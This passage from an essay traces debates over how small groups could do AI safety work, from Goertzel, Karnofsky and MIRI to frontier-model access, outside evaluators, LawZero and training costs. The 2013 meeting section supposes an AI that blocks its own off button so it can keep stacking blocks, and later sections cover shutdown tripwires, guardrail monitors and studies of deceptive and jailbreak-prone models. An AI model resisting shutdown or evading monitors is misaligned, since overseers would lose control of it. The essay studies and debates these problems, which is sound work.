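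In an October 2010 essay, also published on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel attacked what he called the "Scary Idea", the view that anyone who advances towards AGI without a design that is provably safe, or nearly provably safe, will probably cause human extinction. He accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he had not found a clear argument that this was likely, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject.

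If the Scary Idea is true, practical work has to wait for the theory, and Goertzel noted that the institute's researchers were therefore doing no practical work. He wanted to reverse the order, because he thought a group that tries to finish the theory first lacks the data it needs. Researchers would first build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, assistants for scientists, video-game characters and robot butlers. They would study how ethically and intelligently these systems behaved, and develop a theory of both ethics and intelligence from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies from going wrong.

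Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe in advance. A mathematical proof applies to a real machine only under assumptions about physics, which scientists may later revise. It also needs an exact statement of the goal, but human values are vague and keep changing. He thought an AI would learn them better by living among people. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it would use far too much computing power to be practical.

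Believers in the Scary Idea could reply that the experiments might be fatal, because an early system could improve itself to a superhuman level before its makers had learned enough from it. Goertzel thought this very unlikely until an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual. The safety of his proposal depends on that forecast. He was more worried about malicious people getting hold of the early systems.

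The institute hired Luke Muehlhauser in September 2011 and soon made him its executive director. The following year he took up the dispute with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). They discussed a talk that the institute's Anna Salamon gave to Goertzel's class at Rutgers University. By Goertzel's account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers had carefully based it on an explicit theory of Friendliness. Her argument was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be unfriendly.

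Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one roughly like a human's, give it goals that looked friendly, and raise it with care. He said Salamon then argued only that the risk was not zero, so people should be very careful. He had had similar conversations with several others at the institute, including Yudkowsky. He asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition.

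Muehlhauser said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not one that satisfied him. He planned to try to formalise it, then write up arguments for whatever he still believed. This was a significant concession, because the Scary Idea was the institute's reason for putting theory before experiment.

Muehlhauser did have an argument that tests on weak systems could not easily refute. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he and Goertzel debated whether a superhuman AI would keep the goals its makers gave it. Muehlhauser thought it would, and that it would look for ways around any built-in rules that hindered it. If he was right, an artificial toddler that obeyed its rules would show little about what it would do once it was clever enough to evade them. Goertzel replied that intelligence and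 goals are closely linked in practice, so a superintelligence would be very unlikely to pursue a stupid goal such as calculating the digits of pi for ever.

Neither could prove his point. Goertzel admitted that he could rationally defend only the claim that OpenCog might plausibly reach human-level intelligence and turn out benevolent with a good upbringing. He thought that on both sides "reason is far weaker than intuition". He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project but seldom enough to stop somebody else's. That favours people who want to build AGI over an institute that fears the result.

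Goertzel's argument counts against doing the theory first rather than against small groups. OpenCog was fairly small itself, and it shows how much a lack of money can slow a small project. In early 2012 he thought perhaps half of the design was in place, but he was spending much of his time on narrower commercial AI projects to pay his mortgage and put his children through college.

Much of the safety field has since adopted something like Goertzel's order of work by studying LLMs that companies have already built. This gives researchers plenty of data, though from systems they did not design. But Byrnes's objection to the field's focus on LLMs also applies to Goertzel's plan, because experiments on one kind of AI may reveal little about the kind that becomes AGI.

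### Karnofsky's verdict on the institute

GiveWell looks for charities that turn donations into good results. GiveWell (2010) judged that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. In the same post, it described the risks and possible benefits of AI as enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the subject. Two years later, Karnofsky set out his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

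Some of his objections were technical. He thought that even an AGI with supposedly Friendly goals would be extremely dangerous if it acted on them by itself, and that the institute had neglected a safer kind of system, "tool AI". Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. He proposed that such tools might help people design a Friendly AI. He also thought the institute's plan assumed such a specific future that later developments could easily make its work irrelevant.

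Muehlhauser replied that tools have hidden dangers too, so the world would need experts on Friendly AI whichever kind it built. He added that people would have strong incentives to turn tools into agents that act for themselves. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. He also denied that the institute was committed to a single design or forecast, saying that part of its researchers' job would be to work out which research was likely to stay useful.

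Karnofsky also doubted the organisation itself. It had few accomplishments that an outsider could recognise and no impressive endorsements. It also did little to test its abilities in ways that would bring quick feedback, such as developing something with commercial value. These gaps would matter in any charity, but they mattered more in this one because its plan depended on its staff reasoning better than nearly everyone else. Karnofsky thought the staff had not shown that they could. He suspected that they were not sceptical enough of themselves and listened too much to people who shared their assumptions.

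Muehlhauser read a draft before publication and generally agreed with it. He told Karnofsky that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, and that the others were incorrect but had not been clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour because it made him more confident that the institute would deal with the problems.

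In his full reply, Muehlhauser largely conceded the point about endorsements. The institute had three celebrity endorsements on its donation page and had not tried very hard to get others, though he was more impressed that the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI over several pages. He rejected most commercial projects as distractions but agreed that the institute should look for quick feedback wherever it could, which is difficult for people forecasting the next thirty years. He still thought its staff were more rational than most people, but he admitted that they, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the institute's leaders had at times been "pretty irrational" about developing the organisation.

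A theft in 2009 cost the institute $118,000, more than Thiel's campaign had offered to match a few years earlier. When Muehlhauser became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Muehlhauser solved many of the institute's problems by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had solved the same problem elsewhere, and doing what they said. Yudkowsky said he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either.

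One reader worried that if the institute had ignored the standard advice on managing a charity, it might also have ignored some of the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Poor management is only weak evidence of that, since plenty of good scientists are bad administrators. The quality of the research is a better test, but it was not reassuring either. In 2011 Muehlhauser had faced the complaint that academics saw no high-quality research at the institute.

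Muehlhauser's exchange with Goertzel partly supports this. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009 and later turned his talk into a careful paper on the singularity. In the exchange, Muehlhauser said he wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written such a paper ten years earlier. He had since co-written two papers on the basics. Goertzel mostly agreed with the one they discussed, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, but found it somewhat unoriginal because it left out the controversial claims that set the institute apart.

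Muehlhauser blamed the shortage of direct research on a lack of money and people. He said that starting a serious Friendly AI team would take at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptionally gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem. The institute had therefore spent its early years on essays and conferences that might attract both. Karnofsky advised people to put their money into a fund for later use rather than give it to the institute. Muehlhauser replied that the institute was improving quickly and needed money to continue. Both positions were reasonable, but an independent group that needs results to raise money also needs money to produce them. A research group inside a university or company can more easily avoid this problem.

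Muehlhauser still saw advantages in independence. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, published far more and had the university's credibility, but the Singularity Institute was freer to pursue ideas that academics found strange and to try unusual ways of finding talent. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, for example, had been surprisingly good at attracting mathematicians and computer scientists.

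But Muehlhauser did not think the mission depended on his own organisation. He wrote that if somebody launched a more effective group that was just as flexible, the institute should probably close and try to pass on its donors, supporters and best staff. That would meet Karnofsky's objection but not Hanson's, because the new group would still have to outpace the rest of the world if it meant to build the AI itself.

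## The case for small groups doing safety research while others build

A small group that does not try to build AGI does not need to outpace the rest of the world. It can work out theory, make tools that keep other people's systems safe, or test those systems for danger, and leave building AGI to organisations with money and hardware. This plan works only if the group's results apply to the systems that others build, and if the builders are willing to accept the drawbacks of using those results.

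### Safety tools before there was an AI to use them on

Karnofsky worried about the first condition a year before he published his verdict on the institute. In May 2011 he spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who thought highly of the institute. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript and the emails they exchanged afterwards as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

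Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced anything likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little of its research and thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem. He wanted to see tools next, such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut down an AGI if its behaviour departed from what its makers expected. Karnofsky thought this was a bit like designing Facebook before the computer existed, and asked whether "this team, at this time" could build such tools or should stick to raising awareness. Tallinn wanted the team to try, though he did not claim it could succeed, because he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and thought doing nothing was much worse.

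Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might be so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. He suspected that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI wouldn't apply to whatever happened. Karnofsky thought that people who knew nothing about bombs had little to offer a bomb squad that might not be coming.

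In the emails, Karnofsky also argued that if knowledge will be useful only once somebody can build an AGI, people will probably have tools by then that produce it far more efficiently. He imagined a narrow AI that did only philosophy, at a superhuman level, and quickly made the institute's existing work pointless. Tallinn answered that nobody should count on such a tool appearing. He gave AGI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two decades, which he considered too high to wait. Karnofsky found that estimate reasonable but expected many useful narrow AIs to come first.

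He also doubted that builders would want the institute's results, because he expected them to build a tool AI, like a superhuman Google Maps, and have no use for the institute's theory of self-modification. Tallinn thought the owners would soon ask such a system how to improve its own code. Tallinn also saw a benefit that did not depend on any particular design: the AI developers he met who knew about safety had often learned of it through the institute. That is a reason to fund a small group even if its tools never fit the systems others build, though the benefit is closer to awareness-raising, which Tallinn ranked below tools.

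### MIRI's strategy meeting in 2013

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky and Amodei met Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, to argue about MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) released an edited transcript. Muehlhauser gave several reasons for moving the institute towards technical research in 2013. He thought nobody else was going to make the technical progress, and he expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to design the systems. He also said that technical problems attracted cleverer people, and that academics responded to them much more than to essays on strategy. Some of these reasons would hold even if no builder ever used the results.

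Karnofsky asked whether MIRI meant to build its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, or to produce "public goods" that any project could use. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an arbitrary AGI project thirty years later with results that would make its AI safe. He did not think MIRI had to build the Friendly AI itself, but he doubted that anyone could add safety to a finished system. He would accept some ready-made parts, such as a specialised vision program from Google.

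He guessed that 10 per cent of the work was specifying the right goals and 90 per cent was building the rest of the AI so that those goals survived self-improvement. If he was right, a safety group would offer builders a different way to make the whole AI, and a company that had nearly finished its own would have to start again.

Steinhardt argued instead that the more technical work safety researchers do in advance, the later a builder can add the results. Designing for safety from the start takes the least research but the most outreach, because somebody has to persuade the builders early. This is probably the best argument for dividing the work, since a small group could reduce what builders have to do themselves. The argument fails if Yudkowsky was right that some designs can't be made safe later.

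They also disagreed about how much builders would give up for safety. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers look first for a method that works and only then try to understand it, and if that proves hard they give up and use it anyway. Amodei thought the field cared more about transparency than it had twenty years before. Karnofsky expected people to become serious and cooperative once they recognised a technology as dangerous, and he wanted the group to look for historical cases that would test this.

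He also said the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and had to become a field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant academics. Yudkowsky replied that he would like that plan better if he could see how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier. He worried that research on Friendly AI would also help people who ignored the Friendly part. That worry is one reason MIRI later kept results to itself.

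### Handing a problem to academics

A small group that wants a field to take up its problems has to explain them. In the list of disagreements that MIRI (2014) drew up with the participants, Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, because academics know how to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to solve 50 or 80 per cent of a problem before anyone else could take over the rest.

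His example was the difficulty that Löb's theorem raises for an AI that rewrites itself. Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered this a real barrier to building AI, but Yudkowsky said it might not be a barrier at all. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he reckoned that stating it had been about half the work. So MIRI's best-known technical problem was prominent partly because it was easy to hand to others, which does little to answer Amodei's doubt about whether the work would apply to real systems.

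The group then tried to design an AI that pursues a goal but lets people switch it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly reads an input and stops whenever the input is a one. Yudkowsky objected that this described the machine but left out the mind running on it. Suppose an AI wants to stack red blocks as high as possible. If someone switches it off, the stack will be lower, so it has a reason to block the off button and to build itself a new machine without one. After a long exchange, Steinhardt said he understood Yudkowsky's concern. But he thought the hard version of the problem depended on several other unsolved problems, and he couldn't make a convincing case that anyone should work on it yet.

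The exchange favours Yudkowsky's view that plain English is not enough, because Steinhardt was sympathetic, well qualified and able to question the person who had posed the problem. But it may equally show that MIRI made its problems hard to take up by assuming a kind of AI that Steinhardt did not expect anyone to build.

MIRI (2014) summarised a further conversation in which Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural distance might be a bigger obstacle than the length of the argument. Steinhardt would have started from badly engineered systems that people increasingly rely on, and asked how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar paper on "trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people had not been excited by the approach.

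### Does safety research need frontier models?

LLMs made the first condition easier to meet. Researchers no longer had to guess what an advanced AI would look like, because companies were selling early ones. A small group now had to worry about getting enough access to the best systems to study them properly.

Anthropic's founders thought that an outside group could not do the necessary safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave the need to do safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. It argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for having a model help supervise its own training. Researchers also need to see how safety changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous,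 convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from the models themselves.

Renting access to a model would not be enough either. Most customers use a model through an API, a connection that lets them send it text and receive its replies. Anthropic argued in a footnote that some research requires a group to develop its own systems. Its examples were interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), fine-tuning (training a finished model further) and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

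The argument suited Anthropic, which was about to compete in the market for frontier models, and the company acknowledged that such research might speed up the spread of dangerous technology. Its own record was also more mixed than the argument suggests, because a small group could do some of the same work. Its interpretability researchers had made progress on small language models, and it planned to study deception by deliberately training it into models too weak to do harm.

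Anthropic expects many of its goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy to need "large company-wide efforts", according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. This is easy to believe about preventing model theft, which only the model's owner can do. It is less obvious for alignment research, where much of what a small group can do depends on how good the alternatives to a frontier model have become.

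The main alternative is an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads one can look inside it, train it further and reward it for whatever behaviour they like, so the three kinds of work in Anthropic's footnote are all possible without building a model from scratch. Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Outsiders may therefore be able to study a danger within months of its first appearing in the best closed models. That delay hardly matters for lasting problems, such as why models deceive people. But a company deciding whether to release a new model can't wait four months for outsiders to study a comparable one, and the open model may not have the same faults, since a different company trained it differently.

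### Automated researchers on small models

An Anthropic study from August 2026 offers a better test of what researchers can do with small models, and of Karnofsky's prediction that AI tools would overtake safety research done by hand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The faulty models were open-weight, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than frontier models.

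For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the published research, proposed training methods and tested them. Each attempt got about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours, aiming to raise the model's scores on several safety tests at once. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

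Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in AI safety, had written a paper on one of the faults, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. New agents that were given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

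The comparison was uneven, and the team did not treat it as a direct one. The humans submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck. Researchers at the leading companies might also have produced stronger ideas. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply than that their ideas are better than people's. Most of the agents' methods for sycophancy built on an approach published in 2023, and in a single trial the agents did worse without the review of earlier research.

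A small group could repeat most of this work. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the human researchers. At that rate, running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the graphics processors. But the group would depend on Anthropic for its agents, and would lose them if Anthropic raised the price or withdrew access. An open-weight model would make the group more independent, though Chen and colleagues didn't test how well one would do the research.

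A small group could not have run one part of the study, because Anthropic does not give outsiders partly trained models. The team let Claude Sonnet 5 create new training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In around 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early model's score on an automated test of behaviour to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the version Anthropic released. The result covers only the ten faults in the study, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

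If agents can fix any fault that somebody knows how to measure, small groups may be more useful for finding faults and designing the tests. Agents need a test to work towards, and Chen and colleagues see a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests and later refine the methods that agents find. They also warn that some faults have no test because they first appear in frontier models, or were too slight in weaker models for anyone to bother designing one. Others may show up only when an AI works on a task for days. A group without a frontier model would struggle to notice these faults, so Anthropic's argument from 2023 is stronger for discovering new dangers than for repairing familiar ones.

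### Outside evaluators

A small group can study frontier models without building them by asking the companies for access. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate the abilities and safety of its models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does this kind of work for several companies. For instance, it measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by itself.

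The company whose model is being evaluated sets the terms. METR disclosed that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. In return, METR saw more than an ordinary customer could, including the model's written reasoning. This arrangement gives a small group the frontier access that Anthropic considered essential, but it also makes the group less independent, because an evaluator that publishes something unwelcome may not get access to the next model.

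In September 2026 Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, called for "embedded" outside evaluators in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to having them whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to match this. An evaluator inside a company could watch a model being developed and might raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. That would help with the second condition, since builders are more likely to act on a warning before they have spent months training a model. But the pledges were voluntary and gave outsiders no legal right of entry and no power to stop a release.

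### LawZero

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is the closest current example of a small group trying to provide safety research for those building AI. It began with more than a dozen researchers and about $30 million from donors, including Tallinn. That was far more than the early Singularity Institute ever had, but far less than a frontier company spends.

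LawZero's design, which Bengio calls Scientist AI, is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. One part proposes theories that might explain what the system has observed, and another uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Such a system could help scientists directly. It could also act as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

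This is close to the tool AI that Karnofsky recommended, and the participants in the 2013 meeting had already argued about whether anyone could build one. Steinhardt and Amodei found a question-answering machine fairly plausible. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with no goals might be possible, but that it would take fifty years longer to build than a Friendly AI. LLMs were answering questions in fluent English within ten years of the meeting, so he was probably too pessimistic about part of this. Nobody yet knows whether such a system can stay free of goals once it is smarter than people, and LawZero's design depends on it doing so.

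Builders would have to change less to adopt a guardrail than to adopt the redesign Yudkowsky wanted, because they could add it to an agent they had already trained. They would still have to run a second model alongside the first and accept that it would block some of their agent's actions. LawZero planned to start from open-weight models so that it would not have to pay to train one from scratch. But Bengio said at the launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped to demonstrate the method on a small scale and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the frontier models. If he is right about how smart the guardrail must be, LawZero can develop the method by itself but will need somebody else's computers to guard the most capable agents.

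## What money and hardware an attempt would need

LawZero would need somebody else's computers because developers improve today's models largely by spending more on compute. The number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

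More compute makes a model better at predicting the next token, and developers can forecast by how much. Some error always remains, because nobody could predict text perfectly. The rest, the removable error, shrinks in proportion to compute raised to a small negative power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of that power at 0.093 for small models of the standard modern design, and cites an earlier estimate of 0.154 from different data. At 0.093, ten times the compute removes about 19 per cent of the removable error, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times the compute. At 0.154, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent, and halving takes 90 times.

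These returns are poor but predictable, so a company can try a method on small models and estimate what a very expensive run will achieve before paying for it. It is less clear how much a lower prediction error improves useful ability, and the returns may diminish less steeply for practical tasks. The developer also has to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

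### What $10 million buys

A budget converts into compute as follows:

FLOP = budget ÷ price per GPU-hour × 3,600 × effective FLOP per second

Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and a GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for an hour. In a real training run, Nvidia's H100 has an effective speed of about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, some 40 per cent of its theoretical peak. At about $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million buys 5 million GPU-hours, or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

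Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. At the same price and speed, that compute would cost about $28 million for GPT-4 and $700 million for Grok 4.

By late 2026, $2 an hour was too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that price for completed rentals on 16 October, and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones that week. Nebius, a company that rents out computing power, raised its on-demand price for an H100 to $4.50 from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The choice of price more than doubles the bill:

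| Price per H100-hour | Compute for $10 million | Cost of GPT-4's compute | Cost of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (round figure) | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $28 million | $700 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals) | 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $38 million | $950 million |
| $3.53 (advertised median) | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | $49 million | $1.2 billion |
| $4.50 (Nebius) | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $63 million | $1.6 billion |

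Rents for old chips rose in 2026, so a small group may not save money by waiting for them to become cheap. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the H100's rental price has risen 35 per cent since January. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of chips from the H100's generation had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026).

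The group also needs its chips at the same time and in the same place. Matching GPT-4's compute in three months would take about 6,400 H100s running continuously, and matching Grok 4's would take about 160,000. The group may not be able to get them even if it has the money. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that helps AI laboratories find chips to rent, compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs.

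Small customers can also pay more per chip. SpaceX, which rents out computing power, recently cut its price for smaller clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that this brought small customers closer to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google's parent company had been getting. She also reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's computers through 2029, with payments expected to reach $3.1 billion a month, a rate at which $10 million would last less than two and a half hours.

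These sums are for repeating past models, neither of which was a superhuman AI. Nobody knows how much compute an AGI would take. If Byrnes is right that brain-like methods need only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the training would cost less than $40,000 at October's price for completed rentals. A group that expects current methods to work has to plan for a training run larger than Grok 4's.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the costs outside the final run

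The formula gives the price of one successful training run. A developer also pays for failed runs, experiments to plan the final run, staff and data, and then for running the trained model. Running costs have grown with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth up to a tenfold increase in training compute, though each answer costs substantially more. Running a seed AI could cost more than developing it, because it has to keep running while it works on its successor.

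People who think a small budget is enough often point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which performed nearly as well as the best models of the day. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the training cost at $5.576 million.

DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying its total GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. This took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or less than two months. DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU-hours to train the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the final training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

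The number of hours is believable. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Putting 37 billion into the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the training. Over that many hours, each chip would have averaged roughly 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, a little below the speed assumed above for an H100. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* gets about 2.5 million GPU-hours from a similar calculation and concludes that DeepSeek's design still follows the established scaling laws.

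DeepSeek saved a great deal of compute through good engineering. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates as comparable to DeepSeek's model or worse. This is evidence against the claim that only the richest companies can train a model near the frontier.

DeepSeek's published figure of $5.576 million covers only three stages of training. It excludes salaries, data, earlier research, failed attempts, the purchase of the chips, and their rent while DeepSeek was using them for something else. A group that is still working out its methods needs chips all year, and renting the same 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million, more than six times the published figure.

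DeepSeek also had a wealthy owner. Its chief executive said, "Money has never been the problem for us," and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips to China. DeepSeek's success shows that a skilled group with tens of millions of dollars and its own cluster can come close to the leaders, but it is much weaker evidence about a charity that has to raise money for each experiment. DeepSeek has since stayed near the same scale, at least for a time. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only a little more than V3.

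A group can spend much less if it starts from a model someone else has trained. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the resources used to build several open models. One team adapted Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama to Southeast Asian languages in about 76,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $200,000 at October's price for an H100. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $530,000 on the reinforcement learning that made its M1 a reasoning model, using 512 chips for three weeks.

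A small charity could raise sums like these, but it would start with parameters that another organisation had trained for its own purposes. This approach would be worth the money only if Yudkowsky was wrong that nobody can add safety to a finished system.

### Whether better algorithms can replace hardware

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky left open whether better algorithms or better hardware would give the larger advantage. Researchers have since tried to measure how quickly algorithms improve.

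The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year, and by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. It is based on hundreds of published models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into one scale of ability to compare models that had never been given the same test. Its estimates were higher but broadly consistent with earlier ones.

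MIRI's technical governance team got a much larger number in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the training compute needed for an ability falls once some model has reached it. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index, the analysis finds the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through them. For 2023 to 2025, the median fall in compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

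That range is wide because the data were erratic. The compute needed fell twofold a year at one score and 30,000-fold a year at the score just below it. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic pointed out that developers may have trained newer models to do well on these tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to running. The critic still expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about thirteenfold in a year, and so disagreed with the post less than it first appeared.

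According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change these estimates by close to a factor of ten. The paper also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, a small group with a clever idea but ordinary data would miss much of the gain.

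Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain and found little of it in small models. They took a small transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7, so estimates made that way are too high. Even with published figures for improvements the team did not test, the total stayed under 100.

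The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. They estimate that at that scale the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of training text by 3.7, and all other improvements by 2.6. Their combined estimate is a factor of about 3,360. The transformer and the better balance, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic measure.

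They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from new algorithms than small developers have. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had considered this dependence on scale and judged it negligible. The newer study tested it directly, but none of its models had more than 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 rests on a very long extrapolation. People have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and the same effort might have improved the LSTM.

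The finding matters less for an independent group than it first seems, because the study's small training runs are extremely small. A run of 10^16 FLOP, the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms improved only about twentyfold, would cost about two cents today, and one of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would cost about $25,000. A group with $10 million could train at 400 times that larger scale, so it would get the full benefit of the transformer and everything else anyone has published.

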